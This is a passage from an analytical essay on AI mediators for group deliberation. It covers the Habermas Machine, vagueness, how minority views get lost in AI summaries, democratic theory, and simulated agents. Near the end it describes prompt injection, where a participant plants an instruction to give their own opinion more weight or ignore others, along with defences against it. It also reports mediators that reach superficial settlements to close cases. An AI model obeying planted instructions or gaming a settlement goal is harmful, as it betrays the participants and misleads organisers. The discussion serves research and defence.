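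Their prompt still instructs GPT-4o to leave out anything that a member of the target group fundamentally disagrees with. This is a sensible way to raise the lowest rating, but it will remove the disputed point whenever the group is divided.

People write vague statements too. Klingefjord and colleagues list principles that gained broad support in Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's exercise on Polis. One of them, "The AI should always do the right thing", fails all four checks. Two people who disagree about what a chatbot should tell a girl considering an abortion can both vote for it, each assuming that their own answer is the right thing. Klingefjord and colleagues ask whether people who upvote the same comment share a value.

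But their list also includes a specific principle, "The AI should not give advice", which would stop the chatbot from advising the girl at all. So a principle doesn't have to be vague to get broad support on Polis. The examples also come from critics who were proposing an alternative, so we can't tell from them how common vague principles were.

#### Vaguer statements didn't win more support

If vagueness helps people agree, vaguer statements should have wider support. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested this on four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on the climate. Polis had divided the participants in each discussion into two opinion groups. The researchers gave every statement a bridging score, the share of supporters in the group that supported it less, and compared that score with the statement's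 DELTA score.

The researchers found no stable tendency for vaguer statements to do better in any of the four discussions, although they had expected one. They suggest that a vague proposal may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

They also examined statements from the Habermas Machine on eight topics, about 70 per topic, and kept only groups that began with members on both sides. As the statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed with them, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed barely changed. So vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents. This is the best evidence against the idea that mediators succeed by being vague, and it comes from the same kind of small groups in which the Habermas Machine was tested.

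Several limitations weaken this result. DELTA scores are relative, so they can show that one statement about the minimum wage is vaguer than another, but not whether all 70 are too vague. Participants also rated only statements that had survived a predicted vote. That vote may already have eliminated the emptiest and most divisive drafts, which would make any effect of vagueness harder to see. The researchers had no human judgements of ambiguity for these statements or the Polis ones, so they relied on simulated raters. They also didn't adjust for length.

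#### Minority views can disappear from a detailed text

A statement can be full of detail and still leave out what the minority cares about. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions to study AI summaries of public opinion. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. A further 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including representativeness (whether it captures a particular person's opinion) and informativeness (whether it conveys varied, detailed content without repetition). A summary that covers nine points in detail is informative, but it doesn't represent someone whose only point was left out.

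The researchers used these ratings to train an automatic judge, applied it to summaries by 18 models, and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, though the general-purpose models they tried did much worse. When the judge ranked the five models that wrote the original summaries, its order matched the human one exactly on informativeness, but the correlation was only 0.60 on representativeness. Because the judge was weakest on representativeness, the quality that matters most for minorities, the direction of the finding is more trustworthy than any precise estimate of its size.

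Measures of similarity may not detect when a summary leaves out minority views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses earlier research showing that summaries could suppress these views while staying close in meaning to the opinions they summarised. If 90 comments support a new bus lane and 10 oppose it, a summary that mentions only the support will resemble most of the comments. Hafid and colleagues cite the loss of minority voices as a weakness of AI summaries, and their method selects opinions that participants wrote instead of merging them into one text.

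These findings apply only partly to an AI mediator. A summary should report the minority's position even if everyone else rejects it, but a group statement may leave it out because the group can't jointly endorse it. The omission misleads readers who take the statement as a full account of what the group thinks.

### What the Habermas Machine's ratings leave open

Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those by human mediators. This is evidence that the machine's statements weren't bland, since platitudes would probably have scored badly. The statements about compulsory voting and speed limits also pass at least the first check, because each took a position that one group member disagreed with.

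A high rating for informativeness doesn't show that a statement would settle anything. A paragraph can explain how low pay affects families and how high wages affect small firms without specifying what the minimum wage should be. The comparison was also with text written by amateurs, so the ratings can't show whether either text said enough.

Endorsement is also hard to interpret. Tessler and colleagues (2026) define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. Someone can endorse a statement in this sense and still object to a policy based on it.

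Sharoff says that the revised statements ensured that dissenting voices were mentioned, but the minority's greater weight after the critiques could also come from vaguer wording. Researchers could test this by checking whether each of the minority's objections appears in the revised text, and by comparing the DELTA scores of the first and revised statements.

### How the three outputs do on the checks

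Group statements are the most open to the criticism that they say too little, because a single text has to satisfy people who disagree. The examples show that, in groups of about five, these statements can exclude positions and address real decisions, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will. The evidence on how opponents read them comes from simulated raters. Tessler and colleagues mention an alternative, a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This wouldn't settle Y, but it would make the disagreement visible, so readers wouldn't mistake an omission for agreement.

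Slates exclude positions better, because a supporter and an opponent of legal abortion can each have a statement that contradicts the other's. But individual statements can still be vague. In the abortion study, the fifth statement doesn't say whether a woman who is ten weeks pregnant after her contraception failed should be able to have an abortion. Even the statement against abortion allows it "under specific circumstances" but doesn't name them, so people who would make very different exceptions can all accept the statement. The three statements in favour of legal abortion don't mention a time limit.

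The slate of statements should be judged by whether a reader can tell from it what people think and how many of them think it, since it isn't meant to settle what the law should be. The vague fifth statement makes this harder, as does the lack of a statement for people who favoured a limit after the first trimester.

The moral graph is harder to judge. Its values cards are much more specific than "freedom" or "authority". Klingefjord and colleagues require values to be clear enough for people to judge a language model's behaviour by them, a requirement similar to the check on concrete decisions. A card about encouraging the girl to make her own choice rules out a reply that simply tells her not to have an abortion. It doesn't rule out any position on abortion law, because participants weren't answering a question about the law.

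Opponents may also read the same card differently. One criterion from the trial is whether ChatGPT can help the person find wiser and more experienced people in their life. A participant who opposes abortion might picture the girl's pastor, while one who supports abortion rights might picture an aunt who once had an abortion. Both could approve the card and then object to the other's idea of a good reply. A simple test would be to show people from both sides several replies and ask which ones follow the card. Participants in the trial never saw how a chatbot guided by their cards would answer the girl, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work.

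## Should a divided group be looking for agreement at all?

More specific drafting would answer the complaint that shared texts are bland, but some political theorists doubt that a divided group should be looking for a shared text at all, or that members' approval gives such a text any authority.

Suppose five residents each tell an AI mediator privately whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. The mediator drafts a statement that the police may scan crowds only with a warrant, and only to find suspects in serious crimes. All five endorse it. The statement is specific enough to settle real cases, but the residents never talked to each other. Jürgen Habermas, John Rawls, Cass Sunstein and Chantal Mouffe give four different accounts of what such an endorsement is worth.

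### Does agreement need an exchange of reasons?

For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a fair discussion. This view assumes that when people talk to each other, they take it for granted that anyone may challenge a claim and ask for reasons, as Chatterjee (2026) explains in *Jürgen Habermas saw deliberation as democracy’s lifeblood*. An agreement that comes out of that exchange of reasons has much more authority than one that comes from pressure or bargaining.

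In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), Habermas argued that people have to hold the discussion themselves, partly because each person needs the chance to correct how others describe their interests. He therefore ruled out simulating the discussion, even though the test is about what people *could* accept and a good enough model might seem able to predict that. Having a model predict how people would vote among drafts is very close to such a simulation.

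One of the five residents might know that the software misidentifies some ethnic groups more often than others. In a discussion, the other four would have to answer her. With private submissions, they learn of her point only if it appears in a draft that wins the predicted vote. The winner depends on the reward model's predictions of how people will rank the drafts, regardless of whether her argument is good. The Habermas Machine's critique round lets her object to the text, but nobody has to reply.

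By this standard, the mediator has found a promising proposal, but the discussion that could give it authority hasn't started. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a post on the blog Habermas-Rawls, Habermas told a German newspaper that the researchers behind the machine had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion.

### Agreeing for different reasons

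Rawls started from the fact that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that they can still support the same principles of justice, each for reasons that come from their own view. He called this an overlapping consensus. (It is a separate idea from the Rawlsian rule, which protects the least satisfied member.)

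Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century accepted toleration only because neither could win, and either side would have imposed its faith if it had become dominant. An overlapping consensus survives changes in power because people support the principle for its own sake.

This suggests asking people whether they would still endorse a group statement if their side became a large majority. The resident who wants unrestricted scanning may accept the warrant rule only because he expects that the others would otherwise ban the technology. His rating would look the same as that of someone who thinks the rule is right.

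Private submissions are less of a problem for Rawls than for Habermas, because each person can find support for a principle in their own beliefs. The drafting method is a bigger problem for him, because an AI mediator starts from people's existing opinions. Rawls warned that a theory is "political in the wrong way" if it strikes a balance between the views people happen to hold. He wanted to work out the principles on their own merits first, then ask whether people with different views could support them. But he was writing about constitutions and basic justice, and he didn't expect this kind of consensus on every ordinary policy.

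Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observes that judges who disagree about the foundations of law can often agree on who should win a case. People can also agree to protect an endangered species when one cares about duties to nature, another about the ecosystem, and another about medicines the species might provide. Leaving the theory open lets them act, and it shows a kind of respect, since nobody has to defeat anyone else's deepest beliefs to get a decision.

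Of the four, Sunstein is the most encouraging for a machine-drafted text. The residents can adopt the warrant rule without meeting, whether they care about privacy, police errors or cost. But it matters whether people leave open their reasons or the rule itself. Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people accept an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires. Constitutions often work this way, and they leave the hard decisions to somebody else.

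In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine's outputs as statements of shared values, written in the first person plural. Some also take a position on policy, but a statement that contains only shared values leaves people without an agreement on what to do. A council that wants something to act on would do better to ask the mediator for a rule and let residents keep their own reasons for supporting it. Even then, people can agree on an unjust practice, and Sunstein accepts that someone may need to reopen the deeper questions.

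### What a consensus can hide

Mouffe thinks the search for consensus rests on a misunderstanding of politics. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she argues that every consensus is a temporary result of power and always excludes somebody. She wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over policy but accept each other's right to do so. Adversaries are both committed to liberty and equality but disagree about what those words mean.

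Suppose one of the five residents wants to ban facial recognition completely. She endorses the warrant rule because it is the best text on offer, and the council publishes it as the residents' common view. The record no longer shows her opposition, and if she campaigns for a ban next month, she will seem to be going back on her word. For Mouffe, hiding opposition in this way is the main danger of such a text, and private drafting makes it worse because no other resident saw what she gave up.

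Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, point out that summarising becomes a decision procedure when it turns many different inputs into one output. A person or program has decided what to leave out. Even a statement that lists the group's disagreements has this problem, since the mediator still chooses how to describe them.

Mouffe's account is more useful as a warning than as a procedure, because it offers little guidance on how five people who need a rule by Thursday should choose one. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), which applies her kind of pluralism to design work, describes how pushing for harmony can silence important disagreements. But it also warns that inviting conflict doesn't automatically improve results and can become tokenism.

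### Critics of the Habermas Machine, and the replies

In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that finding consensus without human interaction can't reasonably be called deliberation. Private mediation avoids friction between people, but he thinks this friction contributes much to democracy because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value. He also objects that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. If they didn't, the machine may have produced only "a linguistic compromise".

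Tessler and colleagues (2026) concede part of this. They accept that private mediation largely loses trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. In defence of private mediation, they say that people may speak more honestly when nobody is judging them and they can give their views anonymously. They add that a citizens' assembly may do a great deal for its members, but its decisions can affect far more people who had no part in it.

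How good this reply is depends on the alternative. Written submissions and a drafted statement are an improvement if a city would otherwise consult nobody, but Sætra's objection is much stronger if the city would otherwise hold an assembly. Tessler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues, in which people rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as discussions with a human one. But those participants were talking to each other, so the study supports using AI to assist a conversation more than using it to replace one.

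People may also trust the machine for the wrong reasons. Sætra argues that if a text seems neutral because a computer wrote it, people may examine it less carefully. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg similarly suggest that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method, according to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the predicted rankings. That would help with mistakes about individuals, but it wouldn't explain why one voting rule is better than another.

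Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, another response to the *Science* paper, point out that the Schulze method ignores how much each person has at stake. If a council asks five people whether to close a day centre that only one of them uses, the method counts her ranking once, like everyone else's, so she can't show that she has more to lose.

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik published a commentary, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), in the same issue of *Science* as the original study. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that governments and other bodies often fail to reflect people's interests because they lack information about the range of views. Where this is true, a mediator can help. But if a government already knows what most voters want and has other reasons not to do it, a better statement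 of their opinion won't change much. Tessler and colleagues say that the machine's texts are proposals for people to discuss, revise or reject, and they leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), Christian List and John Dryzek suggest the more modest goal of agreeing on what a dispute is about, even if people disagree on the answer. List calls this meta-agreement, and it has a precise benefit for voting.

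Suppose residents are choosing between no facial recognition for the police, scanning with a warrant, and unrestricted scanning. If they all see the question as how much power the police should have, they can place the options on a line in that order. Each resident has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With three options, this means nobody ranks the middle one last.

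If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. This rules out Condorcet's paradox, in which each of the three options comes last for one voter. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite wins a majority against every alternative.

Suppose two residents want no scanning, two want unrestricted scanning, and one wants warrants. All five see the warrant rule as the middle option, and it beats each of the others by 3 to 2. The vote has a stable winner even though nobody has changed their mind. This gets around Arrow's theorem by relaxing his condition that the procedure must work whatever rankings people have.

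There is some evidence that discussion produces this kind of order. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives information and talks in small groups. Preferences generally became closer to single-peaked, especially on less familiar issues.

But some disputes don't fit on a line. A resident might rank the middle option last because she thinks warrants only make a bad technology look respectable. Whoever chooses the line also has some power over the outcome, as Mouffe would point out. If a person opposes abortion because she believes it kills someone, a scale of weeks leaves out her main objection.

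Simon Niemeyer and Dryzek use a broader idea, meta-consensus, for a shared understanding of how values and arguments relate to the options. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes how researchers measure it. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of people, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings match, how closely their rankings match, and the gap between the two:

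Deliberative Reason Index = 1 − 2 × the average gap

If two residents' ratings correlate at −0.5 and their policy rankings at −0.4, the gap is only 0.1, so they disagree about the policy roughly as much as one would expect from their different concerns. If another pair's ratings correlate at 0.7 but their rankings at −0.3, the gap is 1.0, which suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected their concerns to the options. A group can therefore score well while remaining divided. The Habermas Machine's agreement score would not reflect this at all, because it counts only which side each person is on.

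Flechtner used the index to test groups of five AI agents in 1,980 discussions on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but their scores on the index rose only slightly, mostly on practical questions. The agents also started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. These results are a serious problem for simulated deliberation, but they are less relevant to a mediator that works from real people's opinions and lets them vote.

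### Systems that don't write the group's answer

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that finds agreement among things people have said from AI that writes a statement for them. It argues that AI should do the former, as Polis largely does, and never reach conclusions on participants' behalf. Other systems avoid producing a common text in different ways.

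#### Reporting that nobody agreed

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for policymakers that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. The tool was designed around needs that United Nations staff had described. A language model proposes stakeholders in a policy, each with a background and an ethical outlook, and AI agents play them in a debate. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if no agent answers it. The program uses the resulting map of arguments to work out which proposals survive. It then reports the reasons for each position and evaluates the proposals by several standards, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

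KITA AI avoids hiding a conflict behind a compromise, but the people in its debate are invented, so Flechtner's finding that AI agents start out too similar applies directly. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that later stages can't recover a voice missing from the original list, and that nobody should treat the output as a public consultation. They don't report a trial with people. For now, KITA AI looks most useful for drawing up a list of objections before asking the public.

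#### Practising compromise

*Agora* leaves the writing to people and trains them to do it better. It draws on interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic workers. A user drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. The user can then listen to recordings of interviewees explaining their experiences, revise the draft and try again.

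In a trial with 44 students, one group heard recordings that explained why support changed, while the control group saw only how it changed. Both groups ended up with predicted support of about 70% to 75%. The students who heard the recordings wrote statements that acknowledged other perspectives more often, and they reported understanding other people better. One student in the control group described making a statement "as neutral as possible" by adding words that masked its meaning.

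So people who see only a support score can learn to be vague, much as a language model can. The trial was small, and it didn't test whether students became better at reaching agreement with a real opponent. The researchers also paid a $50 bonus for the policies with the most support, which gave students a financial reason to seek a high score.

#### Preparing people to talk

The best evidence for a different use of AI comes from a larger experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or federal funding for public broadcasting. Participants first spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked them to explain their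 view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Some answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot. The rest watched an unrelated video.

The groups then discussed the policy by text, without AI. Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, measured by how well people justified their claims, respected counterarguments and looked for common solutions. About 62% of these groups scored above the typical group that had watched the video, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had made no difference. Writing alone didn't produce a detectable improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

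The benefit appeared mainly in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposite sides. In the other 88, the three activities led to discussions of similar quality. Participants changed their opinions by about the same total amount in all three conditions, but those who had used the chatbot did more of their reconsidering before the discussion. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot wasn't steering them. That is reasonable for the overall amount of change, but a chatbot could still affect which arguments people brought to the discussion.

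Opinions within groups moved closer together in every condition. They moved most after the chatbot, but the researchers tested each change separately and didn't report whether the differences between conditions were larger than chance would explain.

The quality scores also need some caution because the same language model, Gemma 4, acted as the chatbot and graded the discussions. It may have favoured habits of speech that participants had picked up from it, though the researchers did check 108 messages by hand and compared the grades with another model's. Flechtner's more basic objection is that this type of measure captures how people talk and not whether they reason together. Adding the Deliberative Reason Index to a similar experiment would be a good next step.

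Even so, this use of AI avoids several objections to private mediation. People still have to answer each other, as Habermas wanted, and AI isn't used to declare what they agree on. But this approach doesn't produce a decision.

### Which disputes suit which aim

A common statement makes most sense when a group has to present a single position and its members already share much of the goal, as when a neighbourhood association writes to the council about a dangerous junction. If the members want the same crossing for different reasons, Sunstein's kind of agreement is enough, and arguing about the reasons would waste their time.

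When a decision is due and people won't agree, clarifying the options and voting is usually more honest than pressing for agreement. Meta-agreement helps most when the options differ by degree, as with the level of a tax, and is less likely to help when the sides disagree about what the question is. In that case, a slate or a report of the disagreement is a better record. Preparation followed by discussion is worth the effort if the two sides have to go on living together.

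People in a dispute over scarce goods can trade if they want different things. If two clubs share a sports hall, for example, one can take the evenings it cares about and the other can take the storage. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), an AI mediator increased the total value that the parties obtained in disputes that allowed such trades, but it didn't significantly change how often they failed to reach a deal.

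If two clubs want the same Tuesday evening, rewording a proposal will not let both have it. They need a rule for who goes without, such as a rota, a lottery or a vote. Allocating donated kidneys also requires such a rule, and the hard part was deciding how much weight to give to medical urgency, waiting time and expected years of life.

A search for consensus is least suited to disputes over power. If tenants want the right to challenge evictions and their landlord wants to keep the present rules, requiring a text that both accept gives the landlord a veto, because nothing changes until he agrees. Private submissions also take away one of the tenants' main advantages, their ability to discover how many of them there are and act together.

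A mediator that is rewarded for settling disputes can add to the problem. *ProMediConv* (2026), a test of AI mediators in legal disputes, found that some settled cases with quick, superficial agreements that didn't address every party's claims. In a conflict like the tenants', AI could still help each side prepare its case or understand the other's. But the decision should be made in a negotiation where the tenants can bargain together, or by a court or legislature that can rule against the landlord.

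## How much do the model and its operators shape the result?

An AI mediator can shift a result even when every vote is counted correctly. Before anyone votes, organisers choose the question and the participants and write the model's instructions. The model then condenses people's views, writes drafts and predicts who would like them. Participants see only the few drafts that are left.

### Choosing the question and the people

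A council that asks "Should the police need a warrant to scan crowds with facial recognition?" steers residents away from a ban before they answer. This happens in ordinary consultations too, but in the Habermas Machine trials a language model also proposed the questions.

Participants supply the opinions and, if the system has a trained reward model, the examples from which it learns what people approve of. Tessler and colleagues report that people over 65 were under-represented among the crowdworkers whose data trained the Habermas Machine. The machine later did about as well with a sample that matched the UK population, but that result is an average, and the researchers call for separate tests on particular groups. They are especially concerned about people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, because language models may predict their preferences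 less accurately. If so, a vote based on those predictions would favour articulate people even though it gives every ranking equal weight.

### Whose views survive a summary

The best recent evidence on bias comes from AI summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries under-represent minorities and measured the size of the gap. For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. An automatic judge then scored how well summaries represented each person, from 0 to 1. People who said their view was different scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else on a question about tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on an open question about how AI had changed people's lives.

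The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the range of overall scores across the 18 models, which ran from 0.55 to 0.62. Being in the minority could therefore matter about as much as switching from the best model to the worst.

The researchers also used text embeddings to find opinions that were unusual for their side, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 to 0.04, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The people with unusual opinions and the people who felt outnumbered overlapped by less than ten per cent, so a check that protects one group can easily miss the other. Some of those who felt outnumbered had written fairly ordinary opinions hesitantly, while most people with unusual opinions didn't realise their views were unusual.

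*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) looked at political and language groups. Five models summarised 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original. A speaker scores badly if the summary leaves them out or attributes their argument to someone else.

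The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted more of what other parties' speakers said. They represented speakers of languages other than English less well, even when the models worked from official English translations. This may partly reflect information lost in translation, and the software that compares the texts is also weaker in less common languages. Speaking order mattered more than language. The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the end of a debate and left out many speakers in the middle.

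Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce the effect of speaking order. The effect shrank when the models summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position and proposal, and then combined the summaries in stages. This is encouraging for the layered process that Tessler and colleagues propose for 1,000 residents. But the differences between parties and languages persisted, so a layered process could carry them into the final statement.

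More concrete instructions may work better. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, prompts that make a model first work out how often each view occurs can improve its coverage of minority opinions, though less reliably in smaller models.

All of this applies only indirectly to group statements, and language is a rough stand-in for culture. A mediator that reads five short opinions has much less to leave out than one that reads a parliamentary debate. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference in the American study, perhaps because the opinions were much shorter than speeches.

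### How a small average error can fall on one group

Suppose a model predicts how 100 residents will rate a statement, with an average error of half a point. It could be off by half a point for everyone, or by 0.2 points for 90 residents and 3.2 points for the ten who recently moved to the country, which gives the same average: (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 3.2) / 100 = 0.5.

When a process combines many people's ratings, random errors partly cancel out, but errors with a common cause don't. Suppose the ten newcomers want the council to translate its forms, but the model treats their polite, careful English as a sign of satisfaction. It predicts that they would rate a statement praising the council's services 5 out of 6, when they would rate it 1.8.

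If the slate has ten statements, a group of ten people is large enough to deserve one. But Process 1 may match the newcomers to the statement they dislike and remove them from the pool, so it never looks for the statement they want. Their real ratings would show that their complaint is justified, but the process uses only predicted ratings.

The average prediction error of 0.93 points in the abortion survey is weak evidence of how well the model predicted any particular group. Organisers can measure accuracy separately for each group, but the estimate will be unreliable for a group of ten people.

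Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could ask someone a follow-up question when it is unsure of their preferences, and could also consider a range of possible ratings instead of one best guess. Both ideas help only if the model's uncertainty is realistic, because a model that is wrongly confident that the newcomers are satisfied won't ask them.

### Which drafts people get to choose from

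Even perfect predictions and a fair vote can't make up for a lopsided set of drafts. Suppose five people want the minimum wage to rise by 0%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8%, and each prefers whichever proposal is closest to their own figure. If the drafts propose 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%, the 5% rise beats each of the others by 4 to 1. If the drafts had also included a 3% rise, it would have beaten the 5% rise by 3 to 2.

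Tessler and colleagues say the pool of drafts should ideally reflect majority and minority views in proportion. They suggest checking this with the embedding method used to measure the minority's weight in group statements. They acknowledge that the method is imperfect, because a good compromise may frame the issue in a way that none of the original opinions did.

An operator could also skew the pool of drafts on purpose, perhaps with a single sentence in the prompt, or interfere with the selection. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can write many candidate texts and use the most persuasive one, much like a politician with a team of speechwriters. The Habermas Machine similarly filters drafts by their predicted vote. If an operator secretly gave extra points to drafts that supported the council's own plan, participants would still read four fluent statements and take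 part in an honest vote.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before sharing them, which is a sensible way to catch mistakes. But if anyone edits the text after the final vote, the group hasn't approved the version the organisers publish.

### When agents stand in for people

The model has even more influence when agents replace the participants. Low and colleagues describe work by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who trained language agents to represent people in consensus-finding. They require an agent to lead the group to the same outcome as the person would have. This is a useful target, but an agent might meet it while misstating a lone dissenter's view, because her vote wouldn't have changed the outcome.

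Gudiño-Rosero tested how well models could predict individual choices. Brazilian volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main 2022 presidential candidates. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that assumed people always side with their own political camp. That rule is fairly easy to beat, but the result shows that the models picked up some preferences that cross party lines.

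On Habermolt, agents deliberate for absent users, who seldom correct what their agents write. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one, even though a weekly email highlights an action that may have misrepresented them. Correcting an agent's notes affects its future opinions but not those it has already submitted elsewhere.

Agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents. The similarity is therefore probably not specific to one model.

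#### A replay of 100 human groups

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared simulated groups with real ones. The real groups had discussed the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle, in an online chat. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to decide which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The correct choice is every vowel and every odd number, because only those cards can break the rule.

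Shao created one AI agent for each participant and gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. In the main test, Shao instructed the agents to defend this answer and reminded them of it at every turn. Agents couldn't see the correct answer or the human discussion. They talked to each other, though they could choose to stay silent, and then gave their final answers. Shao used 400 groups to choose the settings and kept another 100 for the test. All the agents in the main test used the same DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in one that reasons before answering.

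A group reached full consensus if all its members gave the same final answer. The table shows how often people did so and how many percentage points higher the figure was for agents:

| Groups compared | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24.0% | +62.0 | +72.0 |
| 98 groups, counting only answers people submitted | 52.0% | +34.0 | +43.9 |
| 45 groups in which everyone spoke | 51.1% | +34.1 | +44.4 |

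The first comparison, which Shao had planned, exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the original dataset keeps their last recorded choice as their final answer, so one silent person can break a consensus that everyone else reached. This problem rarely affects the agents, because they almost always spoke. The other two comparisons reduce it in different ways and give nearly identical results. Shao adopted them only after seeing the data, so their results call for some caution, but the planned comparison found a difference in the same direction.

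Agreement among the agents didn't mean they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, the reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao also ran the original puzzle without letting the agents see each other's messages, and the reasoning agents still all gave the same answer in 91% of groups. Most of their apparent consensus on this puzzle therefore needed no discussion, because copies of one model solved it in the same way. Messages mattered much more in chat mode, where consensus rose from 31% without them to 87% with them.

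This is only indirect evidence about disputes over values, because the puzzle has a correct answer and anyone who follows the logic has a good reason to switch to it. People may fully understand each other's arguments about abortion and still disagree.

Agents may even agree less readily than people in such disputes. Shao ran a small additional test based on a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. The agents held on to their assigned opinions more firmly than the people did. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents agree too easily on every topic.

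The study is a good reason not to use simulated agreement to predict human agreement. Shao's agents replaced the human participants, so the study doesn't show how biased a mediator is.

### Exaggeration and planted instructions

Participants can also try to manipulate the result. Suppose a mediator proposes the average of five people's wage demands. Someone who wants an 8% rise but writes 18% raises the proposal by two percentage points. Letting the group rank several drafts limits this, because the others can reject an extreme one. But exaggerated opinions can still affect which drafts the model writes and how it predicts the group will rank them.

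Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere. They say the system's complexity makes the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict, and that people who use it repeatedly might learn how to influence it.

A participant could also slip an instruction to the model into their written opinion, such as to give their opinion more weight or ignore the others. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because the model receives both the organisers' instructions and the participants' opinions as text and may not reliably treat them differently.

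Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK, and examined how their success varied with the balance of opinions and the rhetoric used. The defence he studied combines a detector for planted instructions, a step that converts opinions into a structured form, and further training of the model. The structured form makes instructions harder to plant, but probably loses some nuance. Fish and colleagues say their process still needs protection against such attacks before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions.

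### Do people endorse the view or the writing?

People may also approve of a statement because it is well argued. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports an experiment on how persuasive current models are. Participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, then rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems moved people about 13 points, while ordinary people moved them 4.7 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3.

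AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching.

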